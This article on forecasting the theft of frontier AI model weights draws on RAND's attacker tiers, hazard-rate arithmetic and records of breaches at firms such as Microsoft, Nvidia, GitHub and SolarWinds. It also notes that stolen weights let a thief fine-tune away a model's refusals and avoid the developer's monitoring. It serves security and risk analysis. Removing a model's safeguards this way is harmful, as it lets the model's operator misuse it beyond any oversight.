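# Forecasting the theft of AI model weights from the record of past intrusions into technology firms

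## What counts as weight theft, and what a base rate is

Forecasting the theft of AI model weights means estimating the probability that a given attacker copies an advanced AI model's weights within a given time. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The most likely victims are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. As of December 2026, no frontier developer had publicly confirmed such a theft, so forecasters can't calculate a rate directly from past thefts. They start from how often intruders have broken into large technology firms and AI developers, then estimate how many of those break-ins would have ended with copied weights.

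### What the weights are and who holds them

During training, software adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model predicts its training data well. The final values are the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a widely used study by the American policy research organisation RAND, examines how to protect them, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

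Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of its development without paying for it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and those figures leave out much of the spending on talent and infrastructure. To use the weights, the thief needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the fixed structure that the weights fit into, and might be able to infer it from the weight files.

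Stolen model weights can be used at once, and in more ways than most data that intruders take from companies. Customer records support fraud or extortion, and source code usually needs a business around it before it earns anything. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on research secrets, points out that whoever holds the weights can run the model and fine-tune it (train it further on new data) without doing any research. A thief can also escape the developer's safeguards. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 study, explained in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that monitoring customers' requests stops mattering once a thief runs the model independently, and that a thief can fine-tune away the model's trained refusals.

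Stolen weights lose value as better models appear, but Nevo said that how much they lose depends on the thief's purpose. A state in a technological race gains a lead that shrinks but may still be worth years. Someone who wants a model for one dangerous task does not care that a more capable one comes out a few months later.

Developers cannot keep the weights in one place. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research on trained models, the company's internal use, public service over the internet, and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model itself. Cloud companies may also hold the weights, because developers run models in their data centres. Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that teams at Google or Amazon with executive backing could extract the weights of Anthropic's model Claude, and that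 this vulnerability breaches Anthropic's published safety policy. Anthropic replied that its cloud environments get the same protections as its other deployments, but declined to discuss particular partners.

The number of people with access matters as much as the number of places. Nevo asked listeners to imagine 50 employees who can read the weights, each with a 2% chance of stealing them. The chance of at least one theft is then about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). However, frontier models take up terabytes, and RAND expects this to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or block than the theft of an architecture, which an engineer can memorise.

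### Theft, leaks and other losses

Weight theft is copying a model's non-public weights, without the developer's permission, to a place the developer does not control. The thief may be an outsider or an employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same rule to research secrets, so an insider with legitimate access acts without authorisation when handing them to an unauthorised party. Reading or altering weights in place does not count as weight theft, because it involves no exfiltration, the security term for moving data out of the victim's systems.

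A leak happens when someone the developer gave the weights to passes them on. RAND, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, reported that this had happened irreversibly to a leading model at least once and perhaps twice by 2024. Meta had supplied its files to approved researchers and Mistral had supplied an early customer, so nobody needed to break into either company. These cases are evidence of how well recipients guard files, but very weak evidence of how well a developer's own network resists intruders. It is harder to classify a case where an attacker breaks into a customer's systems and copies weights held on-premises. This counts as theft because the weights are non-public and the copying is unauthorised, but a forecaster who looks only at breaches of developers would miss it.

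Unauthorised use of a hosted model is a smaller loss than theft of its weights. Someone with a stolen password or access key can query the model, but the weights stay where they are and the developer can close the account. In the report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic treats making its models harder to misuse and protecting their weights from theft as separate aims. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, said that use and misuse are harder to monitor when weights are openly released than when people access a model through the developer's interface.

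Thieves can take code or research ideas without taking any weights. In September 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). A forecaster should log that only as code access. Ideas are even easier to take, since a brief conversation can be enough to convey one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training method can be worth more than any single weight file because it may improve every later model its new owner builds, but only an owner with enough computing power, data and engineers can use it.

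Distillation is training a model on another model's outputs. It copies abilities without taking the weights, and can be a cheap way to build a rival. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported on a flaw in an OpenAI process that could have made distillation cheaper. Estimates of theft are harder to compare when only some of them count distillation. RAND defined its scope as "theft, copying, or mimicry" and lists distillation among 38 methods of attack. An estimate with that scope covers more events than one restricted to copied files, so it should be higher.

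In its analysis of the AI safety bill SB 53, the California State Assembly describes a "critical safety incident" as including unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or exfiltration, but only if a specified result follows. A forecaster who relied on incident reports under that definition would count some events that are not thefts and miss thefts with no visible consequences.

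### Writing a question that has an answer

Consider the question "Will China steal a frontier AI model soon?" Two people could agree on every fact and still give it different probabilities. A repaired version reads:

> During 2027, will an operation directed by the Chinese government copy the complete, non-public weights of the most capable model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google then offers to customers, to a system outside the control of that company and its contractors, without the company's permission?

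The new wording specifies the attacker, which excludes a criminal group or an engineer who acts alone and later moves abroad. It names the victims because the chance that at least one of three companies loses its weights is lower than the chance for a list of twenty that includes those three. It also specifies which model counts, so that the theft of a small, outdated model does not resolve the question the same way as the theft of a flagship. A forecaster who cares about unreleased models needs a different clause and may well reach a different probability, because fewer people and machines have access to those models.

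People outside the operation may never learn the answer even to the repaired question. The usual remedy is to add a companion question that forecasters can be scored on: will one of the three companies or the US government publicly confirm, by 31 December 2028, that such a theft took place in 2027? The probability of confirmation is roughly the probability of the theft multiplied by the disclosure probability, which is the chance that a theft that happened is both detected and made public by a given date. If the theft has a 10% chance and the disclosure probability is 20%, the probability of confirmation is about 2%. For the most capable attackers, the probability of theft can be much higher than the probability of confirmation. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

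### Attacker tiers and security levels

Attackers range from hobbyists to intelligence services, so RAND sorted their operations into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop operations in the tier with the same number.

| Tier | Comparable effort | Budget | Typical operations | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
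| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, low-priority work by capable groups | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates or insiders |
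| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, one year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by leading institutions |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations |

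The tiers describe operations, and one state can run operations in several tiers. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. OC3 includes both insiders and criminal syndicates. Insiders have far less money and expertise, but they are grouped with syndicates because they start with access and because robust defence against either group costs about the same.

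RAND's wording is also weaker towards the top of the scale. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system is one that could plausibly be claimed to do so. To illustrate the effort involved, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built facilities with strictly partitioned systems, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and little freedom to change software. Today's developers are far from that. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, though Anthropic disputes the assessments.

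RAND also published expert scores for how likely an operation in each tier is to succeed with each of the 38 methods. The scores run from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%). Finding and using a previously unknown software flaw, for example, scored 1 for OC1, 4 for OC3 and 5 for OC4. The experts scored the most capable actor in each tier against an average technology company at SL1. They counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even when most of the work remained, so the scores are not probabilities of weight theft.

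### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined set of comparable past cases. That set is called the reference class. Suppose a town has 10,000 bicycles and thieves take 300 of them in a year. The base rate is 3%, and a resident who knows nothing else should put the risk to their own bicycle at about 3% for the next year. If the resident leaves it every night at the railway station, where thieves took 8 of 80 bicycles, then the bicycles left there form a narrower reference class, with a base rate of 10%.

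The station is the better match, but with only 8 thefts, luck could easily have made the number 5 or 12. A broader class gives a steadier rate, but its cases resemble the one at hand less closely. Forecasters of weight theft face the same trade-off. Large technology firms have many years of breach history but mostly hold other kinds of data, while frontier developers hold model weights but have existed for only a short time. To compare such groups fairly, forecasters count exposure in firm-years, where one firm-year is one company observed for one year. Six breaches among 20 companies over five years make 6 per 100 firm-years, or 0.06 a year for each company.

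### The skeleton of the estimate

The whole estimate has three factors for a given attacker and developer:

h = a × f × w

Here a is the number of attempts per year, f is the chance that an attempt gains a foothold (initial working access to the victim's systems), and w is the chance that a foothold ends in copied weights. Their product, h, is a hazard rate, the expected number of thefts per year.

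A hazard rate is not yet a probability, since it can exceed 1. If h stays constant and attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of no theft at all over t years is exp(−h t), so the chance of at least one is:

P = 1 − exp(−h t)

With made-up inputs of 20 attempts a year, a 10% chance of a foothold and a 2% chance of getting from there to the weights, the expected number of thefts a year, h, is 0.04. The probability of at least one theft is then 3.9% over one year and 18% over five. The one-year probability is nearly the same as h when h is small, but at h = 2 it is 86%.

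Each factor depends on who is attacking and how good the defence is. A top cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that total covers all its targets, so only a fraction of it can count towards a. For an insider, f is close to 1 because the employee already has access, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the other two factors. Independence is also doubtful, because one attacker's coordinated campaign often hits many companies at once.

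Public records seldom include failed attempts, which makes a and f hard to estimate separately. Forecasters often don't need to separate them, because the number of successful intrusions per firm-year estimates a × f, to the extent that those intrusions came to light. Forecasters can get this number from the breach histories of large technology firms.

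## Breaches of large technology firms, counted by firm

To estimate a breach rate from past breaches, a forecaster has to choose the firms before looking at their breaches, because a list of famous victims would give a rate that is far too high. This count covers eight firms chosen for their current size: Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, the chip designer Nvidia, the electronics maker Samsung, and SAP, Europe's largest software company. The period from 2010 to 2026 gives 136 firm-years, with 2026 treated as a full year. Nvidia in particular was a much smaller target in 2010 than it is today.

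### Which intrusions count, and how deep they went

To be counted, an intrusion must have given an outsider access to the firm's non-public systems, staff accounts or private code repositories (where developers keep source code). The firm or a government body must have confirmed the access, and the case must have become public between January 2010 and 5 December 2026. Intrusions into subsidiaries count toward the parent firm's total, so Microsoft's total includes those at the code-hosting service GitHub, and Amazon's includes those at the streaming service Twitch.

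The rule leaves out breaches that reached only customer databases, product flaws that exposed only users' accounts, and intrusions at suppliers that never reached the firm. It also leaves out thefts by employees, which need a separate estimate. The counts also omit intrusions by amateurs that became public only through court cases. A Melbourne teenager pleaded guilty in 2018 to breaking into Apple's network and downloading internal files, and a British security researcher admitted in 2019 to entering Microsoft's network. The counts are therefore minimums, even for intrusions that became public.

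Each case gets one of three depths:

- **Access:** the attacker got into a staff computer, account or system, but nobody has confirmed a theft of internal material.
- **Code or email:** the attacker reached internal source code, email or documents, which large numbers of employees use every day.
- **Protected asset:** the attacker obtained something that the firm keeps apart from its ordinary network and lets very few people touch, such as the keys behind its sign-in system.

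Model weights should be protected assets, but researchers and customer-facing systems use them constantly. As a result, many developers probably protect them more tightly than source code and less tightly than a signing key.

In the table, the year is when the case became public, and the delay runs from detection to disclosure unless the cell says otherwise.

| Year | Firm | Attacker | Route | Loss | Who noticed | Delay | Depth |
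|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Google | Group linked to China | Staff computers | Intellectual property, some email access | Google | About a month | Code or email |
| 2013 | Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft | Unidentified | Infected website | None confirmed | The firms | About a month at Facebook | Access |
| 2014 | Microsoft | Syrian Electronic Army, a pro-government group | Deceptive emails | Staff email and documents | Not stated | Weeks | Code or email |
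| 2020 | Microsoft | Russian state | Supplier's tampered update | Some source code | A security firm | Under three weeks | Code or email |
| 2021 | Amazon (Twitch) | Unidentified | Misconfigured server | Source code, payment records | The leaker published it | Same day | Code or email |
| 2022 | Nvidia | Lapsus$, a criminal group | Not disclosed | Internal files, staff credentials | Nvidia | Within a week | Code or email |
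| 2022 | Samsung | Lapsus$ | Not disclosed | Source code for phones | The thieves published it | Three days after the leak | Code or email |
| 2022 | Microsoft | Lapsus$ | One staff account | Portions of source code | Microsoft | Days after the leak | Code or email |
| 2023 | Microsoft | Group linked to China | Forged sign-in tokens | Signing key, customers' email | US State Department | 25 days | Protected asset |
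| 2023 | Microsoft | The same group, in 2021 | Engineer's infected device | Internal documents, identity data | Not stated | Two years after the intrusion | Code or email |
| 2024 | Microsoft | Russian state | Guessed password | Leaders' email, then source code | Microsoft | 7 days for email, 8 weeks for code | Code or email |
| 2026 | Microsoft (GitHub) | TeamPCP, a criminal group | Tampered add-on on a staff device | About 3,800 internal repositories | GitHub | About a day | Code or email |
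| 2026 | Meta | Unidentified | Stolen staff credentials | Source code, some staff data | Not stated | Several weeks | Code or email |
| 2026 | SAP | Unidentified | Staff tokens, according to the press | Unconfirmed | SAP | Days, through the press | Access |

Google's 2010 entry comes from Operation Aurora and Microsoft's 2020 entry from the SolarWinds compromise, both state campaigns that hit many organisations. The 2013 row counts as three intrusions, one for each firm. In 2017 Reuters, citing former employees, reported that intruders in 2013 had also reached Microsoft's database of unfixed software flaws. Microsoft had not disclosed this at the time, so the row is still classed as "access".

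### Three thefts by Lapsus$ in 2022

Lapsus$ stole data and then extorted its victims or simply published it. In February and March 2022 it published material from Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft. Its members relied more on people than on advanced software. Microsoft reported that they bought stolen passwords, paid employees and contractors for access, and talked help desks into resetting accounts. They advertised openly for insiders and sometimes joined the calls where a victim's staff discussed how to respond.

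Lapsus$ got into Microsoft through a single account with limited access. According to CPO Magazine's *Lapsus$ Hackers Accessed and Published Source Code for Microsoft Bing*, the group published 9 gigabytes of files on 20 March and claimed to have code for the Bing search engine, Bing Maps and the voice assistant Cortana. Microsoft was already investigating the account when the group boasted of the theft. The boast made Microsoft's security team act faster and interrupt the attackers while they were still at work, so a quieter group would have had more time.

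Microsoft played down the loss, saying that its security does not depend on keeping its code secret. If so, thefts of Microsoft's code are weak evidence of how well it guards what it does keep secret. The same caution applies to most of the table, because source code is the most common loss listed and many employees need to read code to do their jobs.

Nvidia learned of its intrusion on 23 February and confirmed within a week that the attackers had taken staff credentials and proprietary information. Lapsus$ claimed to have about a terabyte of data. If so, a gang without state backing took nearly as much data from a large firm as a frontier model's weights contain. The leaked files also included two expired code-signing certificates, which identify software as Nvidia's, and other criminals used them to disguise malware. Working certificates would be protected assets, but because these had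 expired, Nvidia is classed under code or email. A stricter judge could put it in the higher category. Samsung confirmed on 7 March that intruders had taken source code for its Galaxy devices.

### The stolen Microsoft signing key

The count includes only one confirmed loss of a protected asset, a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's sign-in system used such keys to sign tokens, which prove a user's identity to other systems, so anyone who held the key could forge tokens. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government used the key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

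The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the work of a US government panel that included outside experts. It describes how several failures combined:

1. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so.
2. During 2021 it stopped replacing keys of this type altogether, after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no alert to warn staff that a key had grown old.
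3. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the checks made Microsoft's business email service accept it too.

With the key and the flaw, the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, could open almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. It used this access on relatively few targets. Microsoft believes the group was weighing the information it wanted against the risk of getting caught.

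The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had paid for a premium log that records access to mailboxes, which few, if any, of the other victims had bought, and its security staff had written their own alerts based on that log. The alerts led the department to contact Microsoft on 16 June 2023, and Microsoft made the intrusion public on 11 July. If the department had bought a cheaper licence without the log, the forged passes might have worked for much longer, and the count of protected assets lost might still be zero.

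By the end of the review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. Its investigators had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 the company announced that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that records a failed program's memory. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, and told the Board so in November, but did not correct the public statement until March 2024. In the corrected post, Microsoft (2023) said its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key leave the secure signing system and that the group had then reached it through an engineer's account.

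That engineer's account has its own row in the table. Storm-0558 had infected the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company that Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft then gave the engineer credentials for its corporate network. Between April and August 2021 the group used this access to read internal documents, and appeared to be looking for material on cloud management and identity systems. Microsoft believes that this intrusion probably led to the one in 2023, but has no direct evidence. If it did, the two rows describe a single operation that took about two years to get from the corporate network to customers' email.

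The Board concluded that the 2023 intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that other cloud providers already had controls that could have blocked or detected this kind of attack. The case therefore partly reflects weaknesses specific to Microsoft, which is a reason to give it less weight when forecasting breaches of Google or Amazon.

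The key was also much smaller than a set of weights, so it was easier to move unnoticed. Microsoft could find no trace of the theft, even after it knew which key to look for.

### The Russian intrusion into Microsoft's email and code

Midnight Blizzard, a group sponsored by the Russian state, broke into Microsoft in late November 2023, five months after the company shut out Storm-0558, which worked for another state. Microsoft (2024) announced the breach on 19 January and said the group had been reading some of its corporate email. The group had tried passwords against many accounts until one worked. That account belonged to an old test environment, but its permissions gave the group access to a very small percentage of the company's mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of employees in cybersecurity and legal roles. The attackers were initially looking for what Microsoft knew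 about them.

Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January, six or seven weeks after it began. A week later, the company said it had no evidence of access to source code or AI systems. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. Some of those emails contained login secrets that customers had shared with the company. The group had also increased its password guessing in February to as much as ten times the January volume. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the systems it hosts for customers were compromised, but did not repeat its earlier statement about AI systems.

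A forecaster who classified this case in January would have missed the code theft. First disclosures describe what investigators have found so far, and later findings usually make an intrusion look deeper, so the most recent entries in the table are the most likely to change. The case also shows that detection may not end an intrusion, because attackers can keep using credentials they have already copied.

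### Code thefts in 2026

The three entries for 2026 all involve source code hosted on GitHub, and the first victim was GitHub. An employee installed a tampered add-on for a widely used code editor, and the attackers copied about 3,800 internal repositories containing proprietary source code and configuration data. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) dates the detection to 18 May, but SiliconANGLE's *GitHub confirms breach of 3,800 internal repos* (2026) dates it to 19 May, the day GitHub announced the breach.

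National Technology News' *GitHub confirms breach affecting thousands of internal repositories* reports that the criminal group TeamPCP offered the files for sale at $50,000 or more. Training a frontier model costs vastly more. If the asking price reflects demand, criminals have had less reason to steal code than they would have to steal weights.

Attackers used stolen credentials to take code from Meta, according to *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, October 2026). Meta said that about 99% of the stolen material was business data, including code for some of its products, according to InternetUA's *Хакери викрали код Meta та дані 1500 людей через GitHub* (2026). The rest was personal data, mostly about employees, which staff had uploaded against company policy. Meta said that the attackers had not breached its internal systems, but it had to replace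 login secrets found in the repositories. Such secrets can turn a theft of code into a more serious breach.

SAP's case is still unclear. The German magazine Der Spiegel reported in November that attackers had obtained employees' authentication tokens and used them to copy and change source code. The company had warned staff several days before the news broke, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Software giant SAP confirms cyber incident amid reports of source code breach*. SAP confirmed an incident and said it had found no unauthorised access to customers' business data. By 4 December it had confirmed neither the token theft nor the code changes, according to Rojas (2026), in *SAP confirms security incident after reports hackers stole employee tokens*. The table therefore records only that the attackers gained access.

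A similar breach occurred in November at the password manager 1Password, a smaller company whose most important asset is the vaults that hold customers' passwords. An attacker took source code and customer account data through an employee's GitHub account, but the vaults were unaffected, according to The Hacker News' *1Password Hacked, Customer Data and Source Code Stolen in GitHub Account Breach* (2026).

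These thefts are better evidence about access to code than about access to weights. An attacker with the right credentials can copy code from a hosting service without first entering the firm's own network. Developers don't normally keep terabytes of weights in code repositories, so someone stealing weights would still need a way into the systems where the model is stored or runs.

### F5 and Twitter

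The rates exclude two well-known victims, F5 and Twitter, although both cases show what determined attackers can do. F5, which makes equipment and software that manage network traffic, is far smaller than the eight firms, and anyone adding it now would be doing so because it was breached. Twitter's best-known espionage case involved employees who already had access.

F5 learned on 9 August 2025 that a state-backed attacker was in its systems. The company said in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the US securities regulator, that the attacker had long-term access to the development environment for BIG-IP, one of its product lines. The stolen files contained parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed. In a letter to F5, US Senator Cassidy dated the start of the access to as early as 2023, so the attacker may have had access for around two years.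 The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported that investigators had attributed the intrusion to a China-based espionage group.

The public learned of the theft on 15 October, 67 days after F5 did. US rules require listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material. The Justice Department can allow a delay, however, and it allowed one for F5 on 12 September. A breach can therefore stay secret for months even when the company has detected it and must by law report it.

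F5 is hard to classify. The stolen code alone would put the breach in the "code or email" category, but the attacker also took a list of unfixed flaws, which could help in breaking into F5's customers and which many firms would guard more closely than code. F5 said it knew of no critical flaws on the list. It found no evidence of access to its financial systems or to the code for NGINX, another of its products, and no sign that anyone had altered its source code. In F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), its security chief described the company's controls as "uneven—strong in some places and not in others". If an AI developer's controls are similarly uneven, the risk of weight theft depends largely on whether the strong ones protect the weights.

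Saudi Arabia recruited employees at Twitter. In November 2019, about four years after the events, US prosecutors publicly charged two former employees with using their access to user data on the kingdom's behalf in 2014 and 2015. One had looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts and left for Saudi Arabia before prosecutors could charge him. A jury convicted the other in 2022, and the court ordered him to forfeit $242,000, roughly the value of the bribes. That amount is well within the $1 million budget that RAND assigns to an OC3 operation.

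The Twitter case shows that a government will pay for an employee's access, and that the price can be modest. Looking up users was close to both men's ordinary work, so neither needed to reach an especially protected asset. A recruiter who wanted weights would likewise look for an employee whose job already involves reading them.

### How steeply the count falls

An intrusion that reached a deeper level also counts at the shallower ones, so the numbers can only fall from top to bottom.

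| Depth reached | Intrusions | Per 100 firm-years | Per 100 firm-years without Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access or deeper | 16 | 11.8 | 6.7 |
| Code or email, or deeper | 12 | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| Protected asset | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

The count falls by only a quarter between attackers gaining access and reaching internal code or email. This is probably because firms rarely announce intrusions that they stop early, so most of the shallow cases are missing. It is hard to believe that three-quarters of all attackers who get into a large firm go on to reach its code or email. The 16 cases are therefore a poor estimate of all footholds.

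The fall from 12 to 1 is more informative, because firms have stronger reasons to disclose a theft of code or email. On this count, about 8% of the publicly known intrusions that reached internal code or email also reached a protected asset. The share rises to 3 out of 14, or about 21%, if Nvidia's certificates count as protected assets, Reuters was right about Microsoft's flaw database, and the press was right about SAP. Unreported thefts of code would make the true share lower, and undetected thefts of protected assets would make it higher. The stolen signing key shows how easily a firm can miss a theft of a protected asset.

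Seven of the eight firms have no confirmed loss of a protected asset in 17 years: Apple, Google, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Samsung and SAP. Apple also has no confirmed theft of code or email by an organised group, and SAP has not acknowledged one. Amazon's only entry is for Twitch, so the record includes no breach of its cloud business, which holds some AI developers' models. These records are encouraging, but without the State Department's alerts, Microsoft would also have no confirmed loss of a protected asset.

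Microsoft accounts for 7 of the 12 intrusions that reached code or email, or 0.41 a year, about ten times the average for the other seven firms. Part of the gap may reflect the weaknesses that the Board criticised. Microsoft is also an unusually attractive target because it hosts governments' email, and some of its intrusions are very well documented. A forecaster has to decide which of these features a frontier developer shares. Frontier developers also hold something that states want, which is a reason to keep Microsoft in the reference class, but including it doubles the average rate per firm.

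The period affects the rate even more. Two of the 12 intrusions became public in the 2010s, a rate of 2.5 per 100 firm-years, and the other 10 have become public since 2020, a rate of about 18 per 100. Some of the increase may come from stricter disclosure rules and from criminals who publish what they steal, and Lapsus$ accounts for three cases. Even so, a forecast for 2027 should give more weight to the recent rate. At that rate, a typical firm on the list has a publicly confirmed intrusion into its code or email about once every five or six years.

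## State intrusion campaigns, counted by campaign

The firm count combines how often attackers try to enter a large technology firm with how often they succeed. Counting by campaign can sometimes separate the two. A campaign is one attacker's coordinated intrusion effort, often against many targets. If an observer knows every target the attacker chose, they can calculate the campaign's success fraction, which is the share of those targets that the attacker breached. This fraction estimates f, the chance that an attempt gains a foothold.

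Counting by campaign also groups breaches that share a cause. The 16 intrusions in the firm count came from 11 campaigns, if Storm-0558's two intrusions into Microsoft were one operation. Shared causes affect forecasts that cover several companies. Suppose each of three AI developers has a 10% chance of a breach next year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 27% (1 − 0.9^3). If the only threat is one campaign that will breach either all three or none, the chance is 10%.

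| Campaign | Chosen targets | Known victims | What the attackers took | Success fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT10's technology thefts, from 2006 | Unknown | More than 45 companies and agencies | Hundreds of gigabytes of technical data | None |
| Operation Aurora, 2009–2010 | Unknown | Google and at least 20 others | Intellectual property, source code | None |
| Cloud Hopper, from 2014 | Unknown | Service providers and clients in at least 12 countries | Intellectual property, business data | None |
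| SolarWinds, 2020 | Unknown, from about 18,000 exposed | 9 US agencies, about 100 companies | Email, files, a security firm's tools | None |
| Russian campaign against technology resellers, 2021 | More than 140 | Up to 14 | Not stated | About 10% |
| AI-assisted Chinese campaign, 2025 | About 30 | Up to 4 | Credentials, proprietary data | About 13% |
| Russian espionage, reported 2026 | More than 20 | At least 8 | Email, drone technology | Perhaps 40% |
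| Chinese-speaking group, reported 2026 | About 50 | At least 3 | Personal records | At least 6% |

### Operation Aurora

Google detected an intrusion into its corporate network in mid-December 2009 and traced it to China. It announced the attack on 12 January 2010 in a blog post, *A new approach to China*, saying that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and had "similarly targeted" at least twenty other large companies, in fields from finance to chemicals. In a March update under the same title, Google called those companies victims.

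The change of word makes a large difference to a forecaster. If the attackers merely targeted the twenty companies, the number of breaches could be from 1 to 21. If all of them were victims, the success rate is 21 out of 21, but only because the list omits every company that kept the attackers out. Other estimates of the number of victims were higher. According to Silicon UK, George Kurtz, then chief technology officer of the security firm McAfee, believed that the attackers had breached at least 30 companies, and perhaps as many as 100, and had stolen source code from several.

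Whether Aurora counts as a success also depends on which goal a forecaster scores. Google said a primary goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that it believed the attack had failed to do so. The intruders seemed to have reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date the account was created.

Three years later, current and former US officials said the intruders had also reached a database with years of information about US surveillance targets, including court orders, according to *China tapped Google server secrets* (The Japan Times, 2013). The database could have shown China which of its agents US investigators were watching, and this appears to have been the purpose of the breach. It is unclear how much the intruders learned.

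Such a database would be a protected asset. The firm count lists Google's case under "code or email" because the story comes from unnamed officials. If the officials were right, 2 rather than 1 of the 12 intrusions that reached code or email also reached a protected asset. The more generous share would rise from 3 out of 14 to 4 out of 14, or about 29%.

### Cloud Hopper and APT10's earlier thefts

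Managed service providers run other organisations' computer systems remotely, so an intruder in one provider may be able to reach many of its clients. APT10, a hacking group that US prosecutors link to China's Ministry of State Security, exploited this in the campaign security researchers named Cloud Hopper. Prosecutors charged two alleged members in December 2018. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* dates the campaign from about 2014 and lists victims in at least 12 countries, including a global financial institution, a biotechnology company and a mining company. Data Center Dynamics' *US charges Chinese hackers over 12 year campaign* names HPE and IBM among the group's victims. Both are large technology firms that are not among the eight in the firm count.

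The charges list the organisations that the group entered but not any that kept it out, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Even with a full list, a forecaster would have to decide whether to count a provider's clients as separate targets. An attacker who breaches one provider and then 20 of its clients could be counted as having one success or 21. Frontier developers are exposed in a similar way when their weights are stored on a cloud company's machines.

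The same indictment describes an earlier APT10 campaign, which began in about 2006 and reached more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies. Prosecutors allege theft from at least 17 of them (15 companies and two NASA centres). They allege access but not theft at more than 25 other companies and a national laboratory.

These numbers can be used to estimate how often APT10 stole data once it got in, but not how often it got in. Taken at face value, they imply that the group stole data from about 38% of the organisations it entered (17 of 45). That is about half the share of intrusions in the firm count that reached code or email, probably because prosecutors can include shallow intrusions that the victims never announced. Both figures in the indictment are minimums, the charges are allegations, and investigators may have missed some thefts. "Technology" in the indictment is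 also a broad category that includes satellites and oil drilling as well as computer processors.

### SolarWinds

In 2020, Russian intruders reached customers of SolarWinds, an American company, through tampered updates to its network management software. According to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*, the security firm FireEye was the first to notice, when it found that intruders had breached its own systems. The US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, in April 2021.

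Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021) that roughly 18,000 organisations had downloaded the malicious update. She said the attackers had compromised 9 federal agencies and about 100 companies, many of them in technology.

Dividing 109 victims by 18,000 downloads gives 0.6%. The 18,000 figure counts the organisations exposed, and the attackers never tried to exploit most of them, so 0.6% is not their success rate. SolarWinds later explained that some customers had not installed the update, while others had installed it on servers with no internet access, where the malicious code could not contact its controllers. The attackers showed interest in very few of the customers whose servers were connected. SolarWinds estimated that the attackers had hacked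 fewer than 100 customers through the update.

The 0.6% therefore mostly measures how selective the attackers were. Their success rate against the organisations they chose to pursue could have been close to 100%, so a forecaster who used 0.6% for f could be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

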